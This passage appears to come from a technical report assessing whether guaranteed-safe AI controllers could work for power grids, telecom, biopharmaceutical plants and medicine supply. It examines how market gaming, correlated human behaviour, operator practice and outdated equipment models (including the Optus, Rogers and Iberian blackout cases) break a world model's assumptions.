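So far, gaming in Britain has mainly raised bills rather than damaged equipment. But Holmberg warns that it moves the day-ahead schedule away from one the grid can physically run. The operator must then correct more in real time, when it has fewer plants to choose from, which could increase the risk of blackouts. In California, companies including Enron played the inc-dec game in a market with two zones. The Hertie School, where Hirth teaches, says that this contributed to the crisis of 2000–01, in which the state suffered blackouts. The crisis also had other causes, so it shows that gaming can contribute to a physical failure, but not how often it will.

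Better market design can remove much of the incentive for inc-dec gaming. All deregulated electricity markets in the United States now set day-ahead prices for individual points on the network, so a northern plant cannot sell at a southern price when the line is full. Holmberg therefore considers such gaming less of a problem there. Italy instead installed new equipment, used its existing lines more fully and redrew its zones. Its costs for redispatch and similar measures fell from €1.47 billion in 2020 to €63 million in 2022. Several things changed at once, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to less gaming.

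### Firms that pool small devices

The candidate task depends on cars, heat pumps and batteries, which mostly consume electricity. Holmberg notes that consumers have played these games less than generators have, because most consumers are too small to take part in real-time markets. This is changing as aggregators, companies that pool small devices, begin to trade for consumers.

Suppose an aggregator controls 10,000 chargers south of the full line. Its customers will need 20 MW tomorrow evening, but it buys 50 MW in the day-ahead market at €50/MWh. When the operator asks for less demand in the south, the aggregator sells back the extra 30 MW at €70/MWh and earns €600 an hour. No driver has to wait for a charge, because nobody was going to use the extra power. If the AI records this as 30 MW of flexible demand and relies on it after a real fault, that demand won't be there to switch off.

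Paying for devices to be available, instead of for each response, doesn't solve the problem. Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of a capacity-based redispatch mechanism*, found that the payment also attracts participants whose changed behaviour increases the need for redispatch. Under certain assumptions, the extra help they offer exactly equals the extra need they create. None of three alternative designs fixed this.

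Holmberg cites an argument by Bjørndalen that gaming is less likely on local grids, partly because the sums are smaller and partly because local operators' behaviour is hard to predict. The second reason might not hold for a verified controller, because regulators and customers would probably want to know its rules, and a firm that knows the rules can calculate what the controller will do.

The world model could include the firms' incentives. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (2025) treats the problem as a "defender-attacker-defender" game, in which the defender moves, the attacker responds and the defender moves again. Such models are useful for finding weak rules, but an equilibrium is not a sound over-approximation of the firms' behavior, because it contains only the moves that are best for each firm under the model's assumptions. A real firm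 may have other contracts or make a mistake. Holmberg's model also assumes two locations, tiny producers and perfectly predictable demand, so a proof based on it would very rarely apply to a real market.

### Networks that cannot agree on a route

Telecommunications firms can disrupt each other's plans without trying to exploit anyone. The internet consists of independent networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which destinations they can reach. Each network chooses among the routes it receives according to its own preferences, which may reflect prices and contracts as well as distance. In *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) asked when these choices converge on stable routes.

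Sometimes networks can't settle on a stable set of routes. Suppose networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to a destination. Network 1 prefers to go through 2, network 2 through 3, and network 3 through 1, but each accepts the detour only if that neighbour is using its own direct link. In a stable arrangement, each network would use its direct link exactly when the next one around the circle doesn't, so direct and indirect routes would have to alternate, which is impossible with three networks. Whatever routes they choose, at least one network will prefer to switch, and its switch will give another a reason to switch.

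When two networks each prefer to send traffic through the other, there are two stable outcomes. Either the first sends its traffic directly and the second routes through it, or the reverse. The ISP Column's *BGP Wedgies* (2004) describes real configurations of this kind, in which an unintended outcome is as stable as the intended one. An engineer could verify the settings of every router in her network and still find traffic on the wrong route after a fault, because the neighbouring networks had settled into the unintended outcome.

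Griffin and colleagues also gave a general condition on routing policies that guarantees a stable result. But networks set their policies with little or no global coordination, so an operator who verifies her own policy can't make the others satisfy the condition. A guarantee for an AI that edits router configurations must therefore either cover only the operator's own network or include assumptions about competitors.

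Putting cells to sleep largely avoids this problem. One company owns the cells and sets all their thresholds, so there are no rival policies to reconcile. If two of its programs kept undoing each other's decisions, the company could change or remove one. Phones move to another cell when theirs goes to sleep, but no firm earns money by making them move.

The main exception is shared infrastructure. Suppose two operators let their customers use each other's rural masts, and each turns off its own mast at night because the other's is usually on. Both controllers behave correctly under their own models, but the area has no signal when both masts are off. A contract that specifies which mast must stay on would prevent this, as long as both controllers have to follow it.

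### Orders that swing more than sales

In a supply chain, each firm sees its customers' orders rather than what patients use. The *bullwhip effect* is the tendency of orders to vary more than sales, with the variation growing at each step away from the final customer. Lee et al. (1997) illustrate it with the "beer game", in which players act as retailers, wholesalers and suppliers and can communicate only through orders. Orders vary more at each step up the chain whether the players are students or managers.

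A simple rule is enough to produce it. Suppose pharmacies, a wholesaler and a factory each try to hold one week's stock, and each assumes that next week's demand will equal this week's. Each then orders (or makes) enough to replace what it has just supplied, plus any change in the stock it wants to hold, which comes to twice this week's demand minus last week's. Suppose also that orders arrive within the week, and that sales rise once, from 100 packs a week to 110, and stay there.

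| Week | Patients buy | Pharmacies order | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

A 10% rise in sales makes the factory increase production by 80% and then cut it by two-thirds, even though nobody is cheating. If an AI replaces the wholesaler and follows a different rule, the demand on the factory will change, and a model fitted to the old orders will no longer describe it.

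Scarcity also gives buyers a strategic reason to over-order. Suppose two hospitals each need 100 packs, only 150 are available, and an AI divides them in proportion to orders. If both order honestly, each gets 75. If one orders 200, it gets 100 and the other gets 50. If both order 200, each gets 75 again, but orders now total 400 packs when the hospitals need only 200. The AI may then commission extra packs that will expire in a warehouse. It could instead allocate stock according to past use, though this would reward whichever hospital used its packs less carefully last year.

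Real bullwhips are usually milder than the one in the table. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied 4,689 public American companies from 1974 to 2008 and found the effect in about two-thirds of them. The average bullwhip was 15.8% of total demand variability and the median 6.7%. The average was a third lower from 1995 onwards than in the two decades before. However, the data are quarterly, and the swings in the table would mostly cancel out within a quarter. The data also cover public companies in general, so a medicine supplier would need its own records.

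Even a moderate increase in the variability of demand requires much more stock if a guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of demand. The warehouse that needed 1,542 packs assumed a standard deviation of 20 packs a week. If its customers' reactions raised that to 30, it would need 2,263 packs (100 + 72.1 × 30). Lee et al. report that innovative companies have controlled the effect by sharing information and planning together along the supply chain. That would narrow the model's assumptions, but it requires cooperation from firms that may also supply competitors.

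### Where the market reaches a factory

Markets play almost no role inside a bioreactor, because one company owns both the vessel and the controller, and the cells' growth rate doesn't respond to prices. Other firms affect the process mainly through what they supply to the plant.

Suppose a supplier has always delivered a nutrient at about 99.5% purity, and the contract allows anything above 98%. If the AI orders on price and accepts every delivery that passes the test, the supplier has a reason to make a cheaper product at 98.1%. A proof based on the average of past deliveries would then no longer apply, but one that covers any purity above 98% would still hold, as long as the test measures the impurities that matter to the cells.

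Electricity trading is the other way the controller could become involved in a market. Holmberg notes that energy-intensive industry is becoming more flexible, which gives it more opportunities to sell reductions in demand. If a drug company let the same AI trade its electricity, cutting the cooling in the middle of a batch could be profitable. The company can avoid this problem by giving the process limits priority over any trade and, if necessary, by buying power under an ordinary contract.

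### Guaranteeing the limits whatever firms bid

Gaming might not matter to a physical guarantee, because electricity flows according to physical laws regardless of contracts. The proof could ignore bids and assume that every plant may do anything its equipment allows. This is another use of sound over-approximation, and it sometimes works well.

Suppose breakers limit the northern plants to 900 MW in total, and northern customers always use at least 100 MW. Then at most 800 MW could flow south, regardless of how much power anyone has sold, so the line that carries 500 MW can't be overloaded by more than 300 MW. If the controller can disconnect that much northern generation before the line overheats, it can guarantee, without assuming anything about the plant owners' motives, that the line stays within its limit.

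It is harder to guarantee that the south still has power. The AI's devices can replace only 150 of the 300 MW, so the operator needs another 150 MW of southern reserve, which it would not have bought based on the old records. At an assumed €10 per megawatt per hour, that costs about €13 million a year for one line. The reserve must also be under firm contract, because a southern plant that is free to declare itself unavailable, or to wait for a higher price, can leave customers without power even though no line is overloaded.

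The reply therefore works for harms that the controller can prevent by switching something off. If the specification requires a supply of something, such as power or medicine, the reply also depends on having a supplier who can't withdraw.

If owners receive market compensation whenever the controller disconnects them, the inc-dec game continues and consumers pay for the curtailment that the proof relies on. Holmberg favours an Irish proposal to connect new generators quickly but curtail them first, possibly without compensation, for up to five years. Withholding compensation removes the reward for overselling, but investors bear more of the cost of congestion. Cost-based compensation is fairer to investors, but it suits power stations, whose fuel use a regulator can estimate, better than household batteries, whose owners may value a full charge very differently from one another.

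Neither rule increases the line's capacity. Germany's payments were cost-based, yet it spent €2.8 billion in 2022 on redispatch and, to a lesser extent, similar measures, according to Holmberg's figures. In Britain, where the market sets the payments, monthly balancing costs reached a record £553 million in September 2026, according to press figures collected in Media Drum World's *Britain’s grid paid record sums to switch wind off and gas on* (2026). The operator attributed this to wind power that the grid couldn't carry. The figures don't separate gaming from ordinary congestion.

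A team could add a spending limit to the specification, but then the proof would again depend on predicting what firms will bid. Without the limit, the team would have a physical guarantee but no bound on the cost of meeting it.

### Closed-boundary scores with firms included

These scores count firms only, and apply to the tasks without new market rules or extra reserves.

| Candidate task | Apparent score | Revised score | Reason |
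|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids: balancing with small devices | 3 | 1 | Firms are identifiable, but they can profit from changing their schedules, and British rules have not reliably stopped them |
| Telecommunications: cell sleeping | 3 | 2 | One operator controls the cells, and contracts can cover shared masts |
| Manufacturing: biopharmaceutical process | 3 | 2 | Contracts and acceptance tests limit what suppliers can change |
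| Logistics: medicine supply | 3 | 1 | Customers and suppliers react to allocations and to each other's orders, with few enforceable limits |

The grid could reach 2 if the operator used cost-based payments or local prices and held enough contracted reserve to cover the physical worst case. Britain's main licence condition would not be enough even if everyone obeyed it, because it applies to licensed generators, while the candidate task relies on firms that pool household devices.

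Logistics scores 1 on the assumption that the company knows who its suppliers' suppliers are. It scores 0 if an unknown factory is the only possible source of an ingredient.

Including firms in the model matters most for the grid. A gatekeeper that checks each dispatch separately had an apparent score of 2 for checkable proof, and none of its other apparent scores was lower. With firms included, the gatekeeper's lowest score is for closed boundary, and a faster proof-checker would not raise it.

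## Human operators and users

Users, operators and engineers can break a world model's assumptions without trying to gain anything, whereas firms change their behaviour to earn money. Users, such as drivers charging their cars, are part of the load. Operators carry out the controller's decisions or override them. Engineers change the system itself, for instance by upgrading a firewall, which can quickly make a correct model out of date.

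### When individual choices average out

Nobody can predict when a particular driver will plug in her car, but a safety guarantee may not require that prediction. Ammann has argued that guaranteed-safe AI suits domains that science understands well and that aren't chaotic. She thinks it is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions in a way that can't be averaged out, for example by the law of large numbers (the tendency of an average over many independent choices to settle near its expected value). She considers electrical grids and supply chains good fits.

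Suppose there are 10,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts, and each is on with probability 0.1 at some moment in the evening. The average load is 10,000 × 0.1 × 7 kW = 7 MW. A single charger's load has a standard deviation of 7 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 2.1 kW. For *n* chargers, any two of which have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

SD = 2.1 kW × √(*n* · (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

If the drivers act independently, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.2 MW. The load would then exceed 8 MW on only one or two evenings in a million, so an 8 MW cable would be safe. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 4.7 MW.

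A correlation of 0.05 is easy to miss. It means that when one charger is on, the chance that another is on rises from 10% to 14.5%. A shared price signal can easily produce it. Suppose an app tells drivers on one evening in ten that electricity is cheap, and 30% of the chargers are then on, compared with 7.8% on other evenings. The average is still 10% and the correlation is about 0.05, but the load on cheap evenings is about 21 MW, which overloads the 8 MW cable, compared with 5.4 MW on the rest.

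Adding more drivers doesn't solve this. With a million chargers, the standard deviation would be 0.3% of the average load if drivers acted independently, but it would still be 67% with the correlation. Ammann's condition therefore depends more on whether people respond to the same things than on how many people there are.

A team that knows about the app can include it in the model. On cheap evenings the drivers are roughly independent again, so the load stays close to 21 MW and the team can prove a limit for those evenings. That limit may not hold when there are shared causes that nobody has listed, such as a cold snap or a faulty update to the chargers. The controller can also be a shared cause. If it holds chargers back during the evening peak, more cars will be waiting when it releases them, and if drivers have an override button, many may press it on the same icy night. The team could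 avoid the problem by assuming that all 10,000 chargers may be on at once, but the cable would then have to carry 70 MW.

### Panic buying

In logistics, the shared signal may be a rumour. Suppose 400 patients each buy a four-week pack of a medicine every four weeks, an average of 100 packs a week in total. If they hear of a possible shortage and each buys one extra pack, demand that week is about 500 packs, although nobody is taking more medicine. A warehouse holding the 171 packs that seemed enough under a normal distribution would run out, and its empty shelves would give other patients a good reason to stock up.

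If each patient bought four extra packs, demand would reach 1,700, more than the 1,542 packs that were supposed to be enough whatever the shape of the distribution. A panic of this size once every 20 years would raise the standard deviation of weekly demand from 20 packs to about 53, and the same formula would then require more than 3,900 packs. Ten years of records without a panic would probably not show this risk.

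An AI that allocates scarce stock can itself cause panic buying, because patients who see a notice that it is rationing a medicine learn that the medicine is scarce. Pharmacies could limit each patient to one pack in any four weeks, so that 400 patients could buy at most 400 packs in one week, whatever they had heard. The proof could then use this bound without assuming that people act independently, though the limit would also stop someone who has lost a pack from replacing it.

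### Why the control room passes over cheaper batteries

Operators present a different problem because they often know things that nobody has written down. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances the grid partly by accepting offers from power plants and batteries to supply more power, and bids to supply less. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, describes the *skip rate* as a measure of how often NESO can't take the cheapest option because of other operational factors. He says some skips are unavoidable because engineers have to consider network constraints and whether equipment is available.

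NESO's *Skip rates* defines two measures of avoidable skips, a broad one that covers all the balancing actions the control room could have taken and a more targeted one called the "post system action" rate. NESO excludes more cases at each stage of the calculation and publishes its reasons.

According to NESO (2026), the targeted rate across all technologies was 39% in July 2026, with 38% for offers and 40% for bids. The rate for offers was 32% in NESO's May figures. Dyke reports a fall from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December 2025, so some of the improvement may have been lost since.

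For batteries alone, ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reported an improvement in July. In September, Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reported that skip rates were rising during the year. Both can be right, since skip rates could be lower in 2026 than in 2025 and still be rising. Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023) cited a trade body's figure of 80% for the winter and spring of 2022–23, but that figure predates NESO's method and isn't comparable.

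Not every skip reflects hidden expertise. NESO calls these skips avoidable, and Dyke credits much of the improvement to better data and systems. New data will also show engineers how much energy each storage unit has available, which suggests that they sometimes skipped batteries because they lacked this information. But NESO has spent 18 months working with the industry to find out what causes the skip rates, and Dyke concludes that there is no single cause. A written record of the engineers' reasons would have made this work much quicker.

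Suppose a grid engineer leaves a cheap battery unused at five o'clock because it holds only half an hour of energy and she expects to need it at six. An AI that minimises cost within the limits on lines, voltage and frequency would use the battery at five. It would meet its specification then, but the grid would have less in reserve at six. The specification's writers could add a rule about reserves once they knew about the engineer's habit.

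One way to find such rules is to run the AI alongside the control room and investigate each disagreement. According to Dyke, the control room took more than 200,000 actions in June 2026. If the AI disagreed with 1% of them, someone would have to explain more than 2,000 disagreements for that month and decide in each case whether the engineer was being careful or was short of time.

The small devices in the candidate task are among the least understood cases. According to ESS News, NESO will investigate why flexible demand from consumers has high skip rates in areas where power lines are near their thermal limits. Until NESO finds out, a team can't tell whether an AI that used these devices more often would correct a bad habit or ignore a sensible precaution.

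### The Optus emergency-call failure

Engineers can do more damage than users or operators, because they can change many people's service at once. On 18 September 2025, emergency calls on the Australian mobile network Optus failed for almost 14 hours in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Kerry Schott's independent review, commissioned by the Optus board, found at least ten mistakes by Optus and its contractor Nokia. TelSoc's *News and Events* carries the trade newsletter CommsDay's detailed account of the review.

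Optus wanted to upgrade 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades had gone well, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). The next firewall was of a type that engineers normally upgrade without isolating it from traffic, as they had in all six earlier upgrades of this type. But an Optus engineer who had doubts about the procedure decided to isolate the firewall as a precaution. Isolating it was safe only if someone diverted the traffic first, and Optus didn't make this clear in its instructions to Nokia.

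Nokia then chose a 2022 procedure that didn't automatically include a diversion, although it had used a newer procedure at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three peer reviews missed the omission. Nokia also classified the job as urgent and as having no impact, so the job bypassed a deeper engineering review.

Soon after midnight, Nokia locked the gateway that carried the calls. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then moved to other gateways. Emergency calls needed a new registration each time, and most didn't get through. The firewall upgrade was scheduled for the following night, so the gateway stayed locked into the afternoon. According to the review, it would have been locked for about six hours if the engineers had done all the work in one night.

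An alert went off within minutes, and Nokia attributed it to the planned work. After a second alert, Optus asked whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated. Checks after the change showed more calls failing, but the engineers missed this too. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra, the company that answers emergency calls, saw nothing unusual either, because calls that never reach it leave no record there.

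From 10:13 a.m., five customers told Optus they couldn't reach the emergency number. Its call-centre staff were following a script about immediate danger and didn't pass the reports on. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. At 2:20 it told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returned within minutes. According to the communications department, DITRDCSA, Optus informed the government at 2:45 and said seven minutes later that up to ten calls might have been affected. In fact, 455 of 605 calls had failed. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) links two deaths to calls that didn't connect.

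Phones are supposed to switch to another company's network when their own can't carry an emergency call, but only 66 calls got through that way. Optus had cut the time its phones spent on a call attempt from 600 seconds to 10, to help certain Google phones that couldn't reconnect after a failed emergency call. Other Australian networks allow 150 to 600 seconds. The review identified the timer as the main technical difference between Optus and other networks, but didn't establish why so many phones failed to switch. Some phones also spent time searching for 3G signals, which Australian networks had switched off.

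Schott blamed a lack of care and of "disciplined adherence to procedure". Surfing Complexity disagrees because the engineers carried out the chosen procedure exactly and the review doesn't explain why they chose it. This objection is convincing for the change itself but less so for the hours of ignored warnings. Legal responsibility is also unsettled. In July 2026 the regulator, ACMA, took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency-call obligations (ACMA, 2026).

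### What a verifier would have caught

Before anyone locked the gateway, a verifier could have checked whether every emergency call would still have a path, much as a network verifier checks whether packets can reach a server. This check would have caught the missing diversion whichever procedure Nokia chose, and it could have applied even to a job labelled "urgent".

The result would have depended on the model, however. If the model had treated all calls alike, the verifier would have found that calls could move to another gateway and approved the change. An accurate model of emergency calls would have needed details of how each make of phone behaves when a call fails. Optus began a deeper study of this only after the outage, starting with Apple and Samsung phones. The modeller could instead have used a much simpler, sound over-approximation, assuming that no phone finds another path by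 itself. The verifier would then have rejected any lock without a diversion. This would occasionally block a harmless change, but that seems acceptable to keep emergency calls working.

The Canadian operator Rogers had a larger failure on 8 July 2022, when more than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for the Canadian regulator, reports that staff deleted a filter while tidying up router configurations. Routing information then flooded the core routers, which crashed within minutes because they had no limit on how much they would accept.

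A check of reachability alone might also have approved that change, because it normally assumes that the routers have enough memory to hold their tables. A checker that compared each configuration with a written design would have been more useful if the design required an overload limit on every core router. In both cases, engineers would have needed to think of the right requirement beforehand. For Rogers, at least, the industry already had good practices against such floods.

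Risk labels contributed to both outages. Rogers had rated its seven-phase upgrade as high-risk, but after the first five phases went well, an algorithm downgraded the sixth to low, so staff could skip laboratory tests and senior approval. Five successes are very weak evidence that the next phase is low-risk. Even if the phases had been identical and independent, a failure rate of 45% per phase would produce five successes in a row about one time in 20. A fast verifier could check every change and make the labels unnecessary, but if verification took hours on a large network, engineers might be tempted to bring the labels back.

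A proof about the planned change would not have shortened either outage. At Optus, it wouldn't have led anyone to investigate the alerts or believe the five callers. Rogers engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because they had made several changes that night and partly because their remote access and phones relied on the network that had failed.

The Rogers radio network kept working during the outage, which is the most worrying detail for the cell-sleeping task. According to Xona Partners, this meant that customers' phones didn't automatically switch to another network for emergency calls. An AI guaranteed only to keep coverage cells on would have met its specification throughout the outage, even though callers failed to reach an ambulance.

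### People inside the factory

For people working beside a robot, a guarantee can cover each individual rather than an average. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at up to 1.6 metres a second, and the robot needs half a second to detect her and stop. She can cover 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm can move another 0.3 metres before it stops, the controller must stop it whenever anyone comes within 1.1 metres. The proof requires only a limit on her speed, not a prediction of where she wants to go. If she might run at 3 metres a second, the distance grows to 1.8 metres, which takes up more floor space.

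Workers are most likely to violate the proof's assumptions when something goes wrong with the production line. A worker clearing a jam may reach around the sensor or prop open a safety gate, because the robot won't move while she is standing where she can see the problem. A good specification therefore has to include a safe way to clear jams.

In a biopharmaceutical plant, a manual intervention can mislead the AI controller without putting anyone in danger. For example, an operator may add a chemical to suppress foam in the vessel. The chemical can also make oxygen dissolve more slowly, so the oxygen reading falls. If nobody records the addition, the controller may treat the drop as a sign that the cells are growing faster than expected and increase their feed, when they need more oxygen. Automatic pumps that record every addition would help, but people would still have to connect the hoses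 and take samples.

Trained staff, locked doors and written batch records limit these interventions better than anything limits what drivers or patients do. But those limits are still only rules, and having many rules was not enough for the Optus engineers.

### Whether removing people would help

If people cause so many failures, it is tempting to remove them. Whether this helps depends on how many failures they also repair. Let *c* be the yearly chance that staff cause a serious failure, *u* the yearly chance that something outside the model would cause one, and *r* the share of those that staff would repair in time. When these chances are small, the total risk with staff is about *c* + (1 − *r*)*u*, and without them it is *u*. Removing the staff therefore helps only if

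*c* > *r* · *u*

Suppose staff cause a serious failure once in 50 years. Suppose also that something unmodelled goes wrong once in ten years, and that staff correct it nine times out of ten before it causes a serious failure. The risk of serious failure is then 0.02 + 0.01 = 3% a year with staff and 10% without them, even though staff cause two-thirds of the observed failures.

Records will usually make removal look better than it is. An engineer who causes an outage gets an official review, but one who notices a strange reading and prevents an outage may not write it down. Company data are therefore much more informative about *c* than about *r*.

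The two outages are not evidence that *r* is close to 1. At Optus, warnings were available for more than 13 hours before anyone acted on them. But people eventually fixed both networks, and at Rogers they had to drive to remote sites to reach the failed routers. An AI working only from Optus's national totals would probably have missed the regional failure too, and better information would have helped either the staff or the AI.

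A compromise would be to let staff switch off the AI or return the system to its last approved state at any time, while the gatekeeper checks every other change, whoever proposes it. This rule would have let staff unlock the Optus gateway immediately. Restoring the Rogers system would have been harder, because nobody knew which of the night's changes to reverse.

The compromise fails when an emergency requires something the specification forbids, such as cutting off one town to save a region. An operator who can't override the gatekeeper may then be unable to prevent a larger failure. If she can override it, the proof no longer covers what she does. The team will have to include in δ the chance that she uses the override wrongly, and estimate that chance from very few cases.

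### Revised scores for specifications and boundaries

The closed-boundary scores start from those that already counted firms.

| Candidate task | Statable specification | Closed boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids: balancing with small devices | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | The physical limits are numbers, but engineers also follow unwritten rules; shared signals can make drivers act together |
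| Telecommunications: cell sleeping | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1–2 | Emergency calls need their own requirement, which engineers can write; rules about network changes have failed badly |
| Manufacturing: biopharmaceutical process | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Procedures and records limit what staff do, if they record every intervention |
| Logistics: medicine supply | 1–2 → 1–2 | 1 → 1 | Panic buying makes fair allocation harder to define, and few rules limit it |

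Telecommunications gets a range of scores because both outages began in the core of the network, while the candidate task concerns radio cells. The outages show that change procedures can fail, but not how often an engineer's change would make a sleeping cell unsafe. An operator could justify the score of 2 by having the gatekeeper check human changes to the cells as well as the AI's.

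## Legacy equipment and out-of-date models

A world model of a power plant needs the laws of physics and facts about that plant, such as the voltage at which its protection relay disconnects it. Engineers have long known the laws, but the facts are easier to get wrong. A contractor may have left the relay on its factory setting, or someone may have changed the setting without updating the drawings. The plant may have no sensor where a measurement is needed. A device may also pass its certification test and then behave differently on site.

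Small errors in these facts can have large effects. Suppose a model has the right equations but assumes that every solar plant stays connected up to 440 kilovolts (kV), when three of the plants actually disconnect at 426, 430 and 434 kV. Those three settings are wrong by 1 to 3%. The grid is at 424 kV and a disturbance adds 3 kV, so the model predicts that the voltage will settle at 427 kV with every plant still connected. On the real grid, losing any one of the three plants raises the voltage by 4 kV. The first plant disconnects at 427 kV, which raises the voltage to 431 kV and disconnects the second, which raises it to 435 kV and disconnects the third.

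### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in Spain and Portugal, where more than 50 million people lost power. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power. Equipment that supplies it raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Heavily loaded lines also absorb reactive power, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

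Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* details the panel's 472-page report. Two oscillations ran through the grid in the half hour before the collapse. The panel traced the first, which began at 12:03 p.m., to unstable power converters in one area of southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19, large parts of the European grid swung against each other. Operators damped both by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. While the oscillations were pulling the voltage down, the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, had disconnected some of its shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power.

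By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages were below 420 kV, within the normal European range, but the grid collapsed less than 90 seconds later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 onwards | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, many small generators also stop or slow down, and the voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation behind it |
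| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained. The generation behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Automatic systems then cut off customers to make up for the lost generation. These systems were designed to counter falling frequency and worked as designed, but disconnecting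 customers raises the voltage further.

### Plants that did not hold the voltage down

Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) puts their power factors between 0.98 and 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars for every megawatt it produces. When the large plants reduced their output by 500 megawatts, the grid could lose about 100 megavars of absorption just as it needed more.

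Most of these plants were following the rules, although Red Eléctrica says they missed their power-factor requirement in about 22% of cases. Old hardware was not the main obstacle either. A presentation by EPRI (2025) notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage, but had not used that capability.

That left the conventional plants, which were supposed to adjust their reactive power to support the voltage. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that several large generators reached their required value less than 75% of the time, and that some seemed to be using the manufacturer's default settings. EPRI explains that under the Spanish rule, a generator passed if it met its target in 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour, so it could miss the target for 15 minutes of every hour without breaking the rule. ENTSO-E adds that the rule did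 not specify how generators should respond to rapid changes, and that they faced no penalty for missing the 75%.

Plants also disconnected too easily. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, which left a margin of 5 kV at most. Some owners had set their relays below the required level, and some relays acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

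The relay could also measure voltage at a different point from the one the rule covers. Red Eléctrica says the Granada transformer disconnected incorrectly because the grid was below 418 kV, but the trip was on the transformer's 220 kV side. Suppose the transformer's ratio had been adjusted while the grid voltage was low, so that 380 kV on the grid side gave 225 kV on the other. If the grid then rose to 418 kV before the ratio changed, the lower-voltage side would reach 418 × 225/380 = 247.5 kV, which is above its 245 kV limit even though the grid is well within its own.

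Red Eléctrica and EPRI both suspect that something like this happened. EPRI notes that in places the voltage rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, which may have been too fast for the mechanical switches that adjust such transformers. They differ over what was to blame. Red Eléctrica, which was defending its own conduct, emphasises plants that broke the rules, while EPRI, whose review was paid for by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, emphasises weak voltage control across the system. The panel's findings support parts of both accounts. In either case, a modeller would have needed the transformer's ratio and the relay's setting.

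### What the operators could see

The control room had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied, according to pv magazine. Red Eléctrica also could not observe generators smaller than 1 MW, which include rooftop solar panels. An operator who sees only the net flow into a town cannot tell a drop in solar output from a rise in consumption. At about 12:22, demand seemed to jump by 845 MW, but Red Eléctrica later attributed nearly 700 MW of this to small generators that had stopped or reduced their output.

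Operators saw that voltage control was weakening. They asked for another gas plant in the south, but it could not be ready before 14:00. EPRI reports that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025, partly because nobody had replaced a generator that became unavailable the night before. Operators had also made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mostly to reactors and lines. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E, and staff did not have time to connect the rest by hand.

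Between 11:04 and 11:09, transformers supplying the railway disconnected at two substations in Zaragoza while the transmission voltage was within its limits. Red Eléctrica describes this as a possible prelude to what happened later. The disconnections were also evidence, 84 minutes before the blackout, that equipment could disconnect at voltages the rules treated as safe.

Investigators had trouble reconstructing what happened even after the fact. Red Eléctrica had no high-speed measurements at two of the substations where plants disconnected, so it relied on slower readings and data from elsewhere. EPRI found that some of the available data was contradictory. An AI that received the same data in real time would have had the same gaps in its information.

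### Whether a proof would have held

In an article on blackouts published less than six weeks after the event, Dalrymple reported that experts at Spain's national grid suspected fluctuations in renewable power followed by problems with synchronization. He suggested that AI could make better decisions about storage and stop renewable sources from destabilising the grid's frequency.

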